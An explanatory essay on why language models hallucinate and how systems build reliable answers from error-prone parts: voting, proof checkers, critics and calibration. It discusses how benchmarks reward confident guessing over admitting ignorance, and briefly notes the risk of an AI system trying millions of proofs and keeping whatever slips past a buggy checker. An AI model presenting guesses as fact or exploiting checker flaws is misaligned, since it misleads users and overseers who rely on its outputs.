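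Random decoding can cause errors. If the right token has a probability of 0.99, sampling will miss it one time in a hundred, and these errors accumulate over a long answer. But sampling can also help, as it did when the small Qwen model computed 378 × 64.

### Different answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, where the output should always be the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the cause to rounding.

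Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token.

A user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. A service processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch. The popular explanation for varying answers is that a graphics chip does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main reason. Repeating one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data gave exactly the same result each time.

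The company asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date of 11 May 1918. They first differed on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Both continuations are true, since Queens is part of New York City. They must have had nearly equal probabilities, because tiny rounding differences were enough to swap them. But both state the same fact, so the near-tie is not evidence that the model lacked information about where Feynman was born.

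When the researchers rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts matched. The rewritten operations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short replies on a smaller model. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang, a program for running language models, has since adopted the method.

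Repeatable output is useful for tracking down faults and for checking other people's results, but it doesn't make the answers any more accurate.

### Missing information

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. No decoding rule could reliably produce the correct date, because the model apparently didn't have the information.

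Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that pretraining leads to errors like this even if the training text contains no falsehoods. Their proof compares producing a true statement with recognising one. Any model that produces text can also serve as a recogniser, because we can accept a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. A model that hardly ever produces falsehoods should therefore be good at spotting them, so one that can't spot them will produce them.

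To make this exact, they divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number in each. They then give the recogniser a test. Half of the statements come from the training text, which is all valid, and half are errors picked at random, each equally likely. The recogniser accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The result is

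err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term err is the probability that the model's output is an error, and err_iiv (short for "is it valid") is the share of test statements that the recogniser gets wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's output is above the cut-off and how often the training text is.

The proof looks separately at falsehoods that the recogniser accepts and valid statements that it rejects:

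1. Each falsehood comes up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|). If the recogniser accepts it, the model produces it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as often.
2. Training text makes up half of the test. So if we double the share of the test that consists of wrongly rejected valid statements, we get the share of training text at or below the cut-off.
3. The share of the model's output at or below the cut-off is the same, give or take δ.
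4. At most |V|/|E| of that output can be valid, because there are only |V| valid statements and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is false.
5. Adding the falsehoods above the cut-off to those below it gives the bound.

Suppose there is only one person, and the model has no information about their birthday. One date is right and 364 are wrong, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the recogniser rejects every date. It classifies all the false dates correctly and the true one incorrectly, so err_iiv is 1/2. Every date is below the cut-off, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both are about 99.7%.

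### Birthdays that appear once

Suppose the training text contains a billion statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that a pretrained model should then get about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reason comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If we remove one statement from the training text at random and treat it as new, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person and the remaining text never mentions them. So if users ask about people as often as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will be about people whose birthdays weren't in the training text, and the model can only guess among 365 dates.

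The errors are therefore about people missing from the text, not those it mentions once. A model could memorise every birthday in the text, including those that appear only once, and still be wrong about 20% of the time.

The full theorem subtracts a little from this figure. If sr is the share of statements that are the only mention and N is the number of statements, then with at least 99% probability

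err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

When δ is 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion statements and about 8% with a million, although the actual rate with a million could still be close to 20%.

### What the bound assumes

The birthday argument applies only to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. It doesn't imply a minimum error rate for arithmetic, because a model that has never seen 473 × 45 can still calculate it.

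When a model gets a sum wrong, the problem is more likely to be what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, and better models can remove errors of this kind. Their simplest example is a predictor that uses only the previous two words. It can't match "her mind" to "She lost it and was completely out of" and "his mind" to the same sentence beginning with "He", because the previous two words are "out of" in both. Across the two sentences, it is wrong at least half the time. A more recent example is counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, perhaps because it processes the word in pieces such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted one.

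The proof also assumes that the training text is entirely true and that each fact has only one wording, but relaxing these assumptions would probably increase errors. The result also depends on there being many more wrong answers than right ones. For a yes-or-no question, the ratio of right to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is 1, so the bound is very weak.

Most importantly, δ has to be small, which is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, if δ were large, raising or lowering all the probabilities above the cut-off by the same factor would reduce the training penalty, and training tends to find such simple improvements.

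Post-training doesn't favor calibration the way pretraining does. OpenAI's figures show that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. The theorem still holds for a finished product, but a product can avoid the errors by giving up calibration. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. Its output looks nothing like the training text, so δ is close to 1 and the bound drops to zero or below.

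Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for pretrained models. Their example is a program with a calculator and a list of questions and answers. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for any question it can't answer with these.

Looking facts up works differently. Once a search has put a page with somebody's birthday into the prompt, the right date is easy to recognise, so err_iiv falls, which lowers the bound. But a search sometimes finds nothing, and then the model has to guess or say it doesn't know.

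### Why models guess

Finished models could say "I don't know" more often than they do. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than declining, even when p is 1/365. Of the ten popular tests they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

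Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I don't know" earns 0, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) × c

This is above zero only if p/(1 − p) is greater than c. To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence t, the test should therefore set

c = t/(1 − t)

For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) Someone who is 80% sure can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points by answering, and someone who is 70% sure can expect to lose 0.2. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%.

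School exams have used the same idea. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five choices. That corresponds to a threshold of 20%, the chance of guessing right at random, so the penalty only removed the expected gain from blind guesses.

Kalai and colleagues want test writers to include the confidence threshold in each question, because otherwise a model has no information about how much caution the grading rewards. They also want this change made to the main tests, since a separate test for hallucination would have little influence if the others still rewarded guessing.

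The paper explains the incentives convincingly, but it doesn't test the explanation by training the same model under different grading rules and measuring how much its guessing changes. Also, penalties for wrong answers help only if a model's confidence at least partly indicates whether it is right.

At least one well-known ranking now does something like this. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes how the testing company combines nine tests into an overall index. One of them tests the model on 3,000 private factual questions without tools. The share of right answers counts for 10% of the index, and avoiding wrong guesses for another 5%. For a model that gets half the questions right and answers half of the rest wrongly, one more wrong answer lowers the index about twice as much as one more right answer raises it. With this penalty of 2, the model should guess only when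 it is more than two-thirds sure.

### How often current models guess

To measure guessing, the company takes the questions a model didn't get right and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The November figures in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

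| Model | Guessing rate | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |

The company calls this the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of all questions that a model answers falsely. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 59%, but only Claude Fable 5.2 answers more questions correctly.

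Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58% of the questions right and answers 11% of the rest wrongly, so fewer than 5% of all its responses are false. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. With a guessing rate of 50%, it gets about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus therefore gives more right answers than Carbon, but nearly four times as many false ones. Carbon is the better choice if a false answer does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is clearly the case for most medical or legal questions but may not be for a pub quiz.

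A low guessing rate isn't a sign of knowledge either. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, has the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 1%. (That result may not be comparable with the table, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions in October.) These models couldn't search the web, so they might do much better in products that let them.

All the models in the table produce text by predicting tokens, but one guesses 4% of the time and another 59%. Differences in training are a more likely explanation for this gap than token prediction.

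### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several papers claim to prove that language models will always hallucinate. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives two main arguments from the theory of computation.

One lists all possible language models and all possible questions, then defines the right answer to the first question as something the first model doesn't output, the right answer to the second as something the second model doesn't output, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong.

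This proof is correct, but it defines the right answers only after seeing the models' outputs. It shows that no model can be right about every truth that somebody could define, which is much weaker than showing that every model must be wrong about a particular subject, such as multiplication. The same argument would apply to a list of pocket calculators, and it wouldn't make them unreliable at sums. The proof also counts any response other than the right answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

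The other argument uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will stop or run forever. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that any language model that always answers yes or no must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, a table could correct those cases, and the model and table together would solve the halting problem.

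This assumes that the model has to answer yes or no. A careful system could say "it stops" after running the program to the end, "it never stops" after finding a proof, and "I don't know" otherwise. It would never be wrong, although it would often be unhelpful. Mohsin and colleagues recognise this option but count it as a different failure, incompleteness. They also point out that people do ask models whether a loop will terminate, but many of those loops are simple enough to settle.

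"Infinitely often" can also be rare. There are infinitely many square numbers, but only 1,000 of the first million numbers are squares.

Mohsin and colleagues add that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts. That is a good reason for models to look things up, as people do. These arguments apply to every computer program, whether or not it uses probabilities, so they can't show that language models are less reliable than conventional software.

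### Knowing how sure to be

Guesses would do less harm if models gave the probability that each was right. Calibration alone wouldn't make those probabilities useful. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet. Similarly, a model that gives all 365 dates the same probability when asked for a stranger's birthday is calibrated without helping anyone find the right date, and it does harm if it then presents one of them as fact.

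Token probabilities aren't a good measure of a model's confidence in an answer, because they reflect how likely a particular wording is. A model could give "Queens" and "New York City" about the same probability without being uncertain about where Feynman was born, since Queens is in New York City.

Kalai and colleagues suggest testing a model's confidence by observing when it answers and when it declines, instead of asking it for a percentage. The tester tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a given threshold, then repeats the test with different thresholds. At a 90% threshold, at least 90% of the answers it gives should be right, and it should decline more often than at 50%. The paper leaves open whether existing models would pass.

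The weights are another source of uncertainty. If developers trained a model again from different random starting weights, it might give a different answer, and a single answer doesn't show how likely that is. Scientists who build conventional simulations have a similar problem with their inputs. *How Science Works* (Highfield, 2026) describes how Peter Coveney's team examined CovidSim, a simulation that influenced British policy early in the Covid pandemic. Nobody knew the exact values of many of its 940 inputs, so the team ran it thousands of times with different plausible values. In one scenario, the average death toll was almost double the figure from the single deterministic run in a famous report. Repeating that run would have produced the same figure without showing how far off it might be.

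The team could do this because only 19 of the inputs had much effect. A neural network can have billions of weights, and nobody knows which ones matter most. In October 2026 Coveney and Wouter Edeling released a method that estimates how uncertainty in the weights affects some of a network's predictions, without first finding the important ones. According to Highfield, no one has yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

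## How can reliable answers be built from a part that makes errors?

A long answer can go wrong even when each step is very likely to be right. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting 100 steps all right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about one in 23,000.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has used this calculation to argue that language models "are doomed". In the seminar slides that PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes, each token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If that chance is e, an answer of n tokens is still correct at the end with probability

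(1 − e)^n

Better training lowers the error rate e, but on this view it only delays the problem. If e is 1% per token, an answer has a 50% chance of staying correct for 69 tokens, and halving e doubles this to 138.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumptions that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it writes.

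Recovery makes an enormous difference. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of introducing a mistake, as before, but that once the working contains a mistake, each later step has a 50% chance of fixing it. If e is the chance of a mistake and r is the chance of a repair, the probability that the working is right settles at

r/(r + e) = 0.5/0.51 ≈ 98%

and stays there however long the answer gets. With no repairs, r is 0 and we are back to LeCun's result.

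Long runs suggest that models do recover from mistakes. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem wrote an average of 30 million tokens each. To have even a 50% chance of writing that much without a mistake, an agent would need to make fewer than one error per 40 million tokens. The agents far more likely made many mistakes and then corrected or abandoned them. A model can't delete a token, but it can write that the last line was wrong and redo it.

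But the model may not notice its mistake. The small Qwen model that made an addition mistake in 473 × 45 at temperature zero gave its answer and stopped. So it is worth looking for methods that don't depend on the model catching its own mistakes.

### Von Neumann's majority votes

The builders of early computers had a similar problem, because their machines contained thousands of valves and relays that could fail at any moment. In a 1956 paper, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to build a reliable machine from such parts.

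The simplest method uses three copies of a part and takes the majority of their outputs. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are, which has probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The part that takes the majority can fail too, and the machine's output can't be more reliable than the last part it passes through. Von Neumann found that repeated three-way votes keep errors under control only if the voting parts fail less than one time in six. To avoid depending on a single final part, his design carried each signal on a large bundle of wires and counted the signal as a 1 if nearly all the wires carried a 1.

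A system that votes on a language model's answers escapes most of this difficulty, because conventional software counts the votes and almost never miscounts.

### Voting on a million moves

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried using voting to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* had begun to fail at seven or eight disks. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, and gave it no tools.

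For each move, the software sends the model a fresh prompt containing the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The software repeats the prompt until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p, and always gives the same wrong answer otherwise. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

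1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

This is because each series of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead can be paired with one that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, by making every right vote wrong and every wrong vote right. The first series has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. This holds for every pair, so the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1.

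The table shows what this means for a model that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time.

| Lead required (k) | Wrong move wins, p = 0.99 | Perfect run of 1,048,575 moves, p = 0.99 | Right move wins, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically never | 40% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically never | 31% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 23% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 16% |

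At p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer and requires only about one more answer per move. A lead of four takes 4.1 answers per move on average. The lead therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps voting practical for very long tasks.

GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand, so Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three votes. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

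The last column of the table shows that voting makes answers less reliable when p is below one half. A model that is right 40% of the time with a single vote is right only 16% of the time with a lead of four, and would be right less than 2% of the time with a lead of ten.

That is the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the right answer is still the most common, so more votes help. The general condition is that no wrong answer is more likely than the right one.

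Voting also works best on small pieces. If a model got each move right 99% of the time and the vote were on lists of 1,000 moves, hardly any two lists would match. In Meyerson and colleagues' formula, where p is the chance of getting a move right, the cost rises by a factor of 1/p for every move added to a piece. At p = 0.99, pieces of 100 moves cost about 2.7 times as much as single moves, and pieces of 1,000 cost about 23,000 times as much.

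Another advantage of small pieces is that the error rate stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. In this experiment, the model saw only the current position and the previous move. When one model wrote out the whole solution, its error rate seemed to go up with the size of the puzzle.

### A known strategy

The run is less impressive as problem solving than as error correction. The researchers had already divided the task into steps, and every prompt contained this strategy:

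1. If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise.
2. If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

This is a complete solution for any even number of disks. A program of a few lines could follow it through all 1,048,575 moves in seconds, without a vote. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this. They distinguish insight, which means finding a strategy, from execution, which means carrying it out, and they wanted to measure only execution. They add that models most often suggest this strategy when the prompt doesn't supply one.

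For most problems, finding the steps is much of the work. In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini break multiplication problems into steps itself and vote on how to do so. With enough votes, the system got every product of two five-digit numbers right and reached 95% accuracy for six-digit numbers. This is promising, but people already knew that multiplication breaks into smaller steps. The researchers leave open whether some important problems can't be broken into steps, or whether finding the steps would take too long.

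### When the votes share a mistake

The voting formula assumes that votes are independent and equally likely to be right, but answers from one model can repeat the same mistake. If the software took every vote at temperature zero and removed the rounding differences, all the votes would be identical, and a thousand would be no more reliable than one. Meyerson and colleagues took the first vote at temperature zero and the rest at 0.1.

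In an encouraging early test, GPT-4.1-mini did the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice and got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, however, a few steps were much harder for the model than the rest, for no obvious reason.

The worst step was 10,241, which took 18 votes. The prompt listed the eleven disks on one peg from bottom to top, starting with disk 14 and ending with disk 2. In the wrong answers that the paper prints, the model read this list backwards, treated disk 14 as the top disk and placed disk 13 on it. The right move was to put disk 2 on disk 13. The wrong votes were split because some had disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, and the software counted these as different answers.

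One step on which most votes share the same mistake is enough to make the whole calculation wrong. If the model has a 40% chance of being right on that step and the wrong votes agree, requiring the winning answer to have a larger lead makes the run more likely to fail, however well the model does on the other million steps.

To reduce shared errors, the researchers discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, instead of trying to repair it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, and a model that keeps writing after a mistake doesn't always recover from it. In one of these long answers, the model treated disk 2 as free to move although disk 1 was on top of it. It then found three legal moves where the strategy allows only one, and went in circles until it ran out of tokens.

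Voting can't supply missing information either, such as a birthday that the model never learned.

### Handing the calculation to a program

When a conventional program can do a step exactly, the system doesn't need a vote. A model asked for 473 × 45 can write a line of code and have the computer do the multiplication.

Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes a symbolic computing system called the Wolfram Language, proposed closely integrating language models with such a system. His *The New World of LLM Functions* describes how a program can call a language model like any other function. The software then converts the model's reply into a symbolic object, such as a city or a colour, that the rest of the program can calculate with. For example, the model can supply the rough sizes of several animals, and the program can sort them.

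Wolfram found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could pick up a pattern from one or two examples but typically failed if "actual computation" was involved. One of his examples required computing 5! + 5, which is 125. Current models can do that, but a program still uses less compute for arithmetic and doesn't get less accurate as the numbers grow.

The program guarantees only that the calculation is done correctly, and the model still has to choose what to calculate. If a model reads the problem about Oliver's kiwis and writes 44 + 58 + 88 − 5, the computer will answer 185 every time.

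### The model proposes and a checker decides

A program can also judge an answer that it couldn't have found. A checker has a big advantage over a vote, because the right answer doesn't have to be common. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 5% chance of answering correctly on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts is correct is 99.4%. A perfect checker would then pick out the right answer. If the wrong attempts all gave the same answer, a majority vote would almost always choose that answer instead.

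The checker must very rarely accept wrong answers, though. Suppose a model writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts, and a test suite wrongly accepts one faulty program in a thousand. If the system keeps trying until a program passes, about half of the programs it accepts will be faulty, because correct programs and faulty ones that pass turn up about equally often. The same flaw in the tests matters more on harder problems, where the model writes correct programs less often.

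In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) built a general design on this division of labour. They had found that the models of the time were poor planners. GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 puzzles about stacking blocks, but only 1 of 600 when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects. Changing the names doesn't affect conventional planning programs.

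In graph colouring, the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. Anyone can check a colouring by looking at each connection in turn, but GPT-4 was as bad at checking colourings as at finding them. Asking it to criticise and improve its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and ended up with a wrong one.

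In LLM-Modulo, a design by Kambhampati and colleagues, a language model proposes a plan and outside critics examine it. Each critic checks one aspect, and any objections go back to the model, which tries again. The system is sound, meaning that it never outputs an invalid plan, if the critics are sound. It is complete, meaning that it finds a valid plan whenever one exists, only if the model can be relied on to propose one.

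*Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applies the design to travel planning. The loop stops when all the critics accept the itinerary or after ten rounds. A model that is bad at planning will therefore often fail to produce an itinerary that passes, but a sound budget critic will never accept one that costs too much.

The claim that models can't check answers looks less plausible than it once did. GPT-6 Astra's answers to the physics problems led Chandra and colleagues to find mistakes in the experts' own solutions. But the argument for outside critics doesn't depend on that claim, because a critic that applies the right rules rejects every plan that breaks them, whether the plan came from GPT-4, a much better model or a person.

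Somebody has to write those rules. A critic that adds up ticket prices won't detect that the traveller has only ten minutes to change airports unless it has a rule about connections. For many tasks, such as writing an essay, nobody can write a complete set of rules. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) points out that people most easily mistake a language model for a good critic on these tasks, because there is no sound critic to compare it with.

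### What a proof checker guarantees

Mathematics has the strictest checkers. Lean, which checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, has a small core program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from results it has already accepted. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), emphasises in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it with independent software. People can therefore accept that a theorem follows from the axioms without trusting Claude or reading 17 million lines.

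The same method works for software. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The AI then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original at every compression level, which a test suite could check for only some inputs.

However, a program that left every file unchanged would satisfy that theorem too, without compressing anything. A proof checker guarantees that the formal statement is true given the axioms, but not that it means what people intended, a problem called the specification gap.

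Small slips can create such a gap. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. A mistake that makes a statement false does little harm, because nobody will be able to prove it.

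Mistakes that make a statement too easy are more dangerous. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* uses the example that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. A faulty translation might replace "greater than 2" with "equal to 4". The new statement, that every prime number equal to 4 is odd, is true only because no such number exists. Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem is worthless because it doesn't establish the original claim.

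The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows how much work it can take to confirm that a formal theorem matches the intended result. A computer could determine whether OpenAI's proof was valid, but Douglas and colleagues say the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In early November they were comparing the formal definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the version written for people. OpenAI's first theorem was slightly too weak, and checking the proof could not have revealed this.

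Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* criticises a formal statement of the Yang–Mills problem that is so faulty that a two-dimensional toy model could satisfy it. In Yang–Mills theory, a fixed formula determines the field's curvature, which describes its strength, from another quantity called the connection. The formal statement treats the two as unrelated data. Among other faults, it also leaves out the operation that distinguishes Yang–Mills theory from simpler theories such as electromagnetism.

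Reading the statement takes much less work than reading the proof, but it can still take a lot. Xena reports that one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's standard library doesn't yet contain. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, needs about 5,600 lines. According to Xena, the best evidence that those lines are right is that an AI system from the company Axiom proved the theorem. A wrong definition of one group would probably have made the list incomplete and the theorem false. But the proof isn't evidence against mistakes that made the theorem easier to prove.

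Sometimes the formal theorem isn't meant to be the paper's main result. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 results that came with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume it did.

The checker can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1.) Lean accepted the disproof only because of a bug in its kernel, as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything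 follows, and Lean's developers issued a fix within an hour.

According to Lean's release notes (2026), an independent checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a different bug in nanoda. As with voting, using two checkers works best when their mistakes are unrelated. Bugs that rarely cause trouble by accident become a much greater threat if an AI system tries millions of proofs and keeps whatever passes.

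Even a perfect proof checker can't establish whether a theory describes the world. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), a Chinese article about AI in physics, contrasts calculations that can be clearly checked with quantum gravity, where the necessary experiments are far beyond current technology. A model could produce a consistent theory of quantum gravity with every derivation checked, but without those experiments nobody would know whether it was true.

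### Whose achievement is the answer?

When a model proposes an answer and another program confirms it, some people credit the combined system, as *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* does. In this view, the model contributes guesses, some very good, but the verifier provides the guarantee, so the success doesn't show that the model can reason by itself.

The Navier–Stokes proof, which no single run of the model produced in full, seems to support this. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* that a coordinated team of agents took 88 hours to find it, and that the result included a formal proof in Lean.

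The opposite view is that the achievement belongs to the model, because a checker doesn't generate ideas, and Lean had existed for years without producing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Models can also do well without feedback from a verifier. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that in September, leading models could solve about 60% of the unpublished physics problems that Chandra and colleagues were collecting. Weeks later, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them. The collection changed in between, so the comparison is rough, but the main difference was a better model, since the agents never got feedback from the grader.

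Much of this disagreement comes from treating finding an answer and making sure it is right as one achievement. To see which part of a system did which, we can imagine replacing or removing that part. If a random text generator had replaced Claude, Lean would have checked its output just as strictly but found nothing worth accepting. Without Lean, the proof by Alpöge and Claude would have been just as valid, but hardly anyone could have been confident in 17 million lines of it. So Alpöge and Claude found the proof, and Lean provided most of the assurance that it was right.

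The same exercise gives a different result for the Tower of Hanoi. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with a program of a few lines would have made the run cheaper and no less reliable. The prompt contained the strategy, so the model didn't have to find it, and the voting made the result reliable.

People also provide some of the assurance. Mathematicians get credit for their theorems even though referees check them, but for the Yang–Mills result the referees had to do more than check. Lean could confirm that OpenAI's first theorem was true, but five physicists had to work out that it wasn't quite the theorem they needed.

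## When is it reasonable to believe an answer?

OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem was backed by a proof checker and five physicists. Someone who asks a language model whether two medicines are safe to take together usually has neither. They may know that the model is right most of the time, but they have to decide whether that is reason enough to believe this particular answer.

### Being right by a good method

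Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) gave the standard account of how a method's success rate can justify a belief. He noticed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce a lot of errors, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. He proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Philosophers call this view process reliabilism.

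On this view, a true belief can be unjustified. Goldman imagines a man called Nelson who believes a very complex mathematical truth because of utterly confused reasoning. Nelson's belief couldn't have been false, since mathematical truths are necessary, but it isn't justified. The process that produces a justified belief doesn't have to be perfect, so the belief can turn out to be false. Goldman doesn't say how reliable a process must be, because he thinks our ordinary idea of justification is vague about this.

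He also points out that we can't expect reasoning to produce truths from false premises. We can only ask that it be conditionally reliable, meaning its conclusions are mostly true when its inputs are. A model that summarises contracts accurately is conditionally reliable, but if the user gives it an outdated contract, the summary will be out of date too.

Two features of Goldman's account make it awkward to apply to language models. He counted only processes inside the believer's own nervous system, though he wasn't sure about this, and a language model is outside it. He also held that people can have justified beliefs without knowing that the process behind them is reliable. *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief* (Rabinowitz, 2006) discusses a well-known objection to this second view. Suppose a clairvoyant woman can reliably see distant events but has no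 reason to think she can. Many philosophers would say that her beliefs about those events aren't justified. Someone who believes a reliable model without any idea how often it is right is in much the same position, so a user needs both a reliable model and evidence that it is reliable.

### Which questions count as similar?

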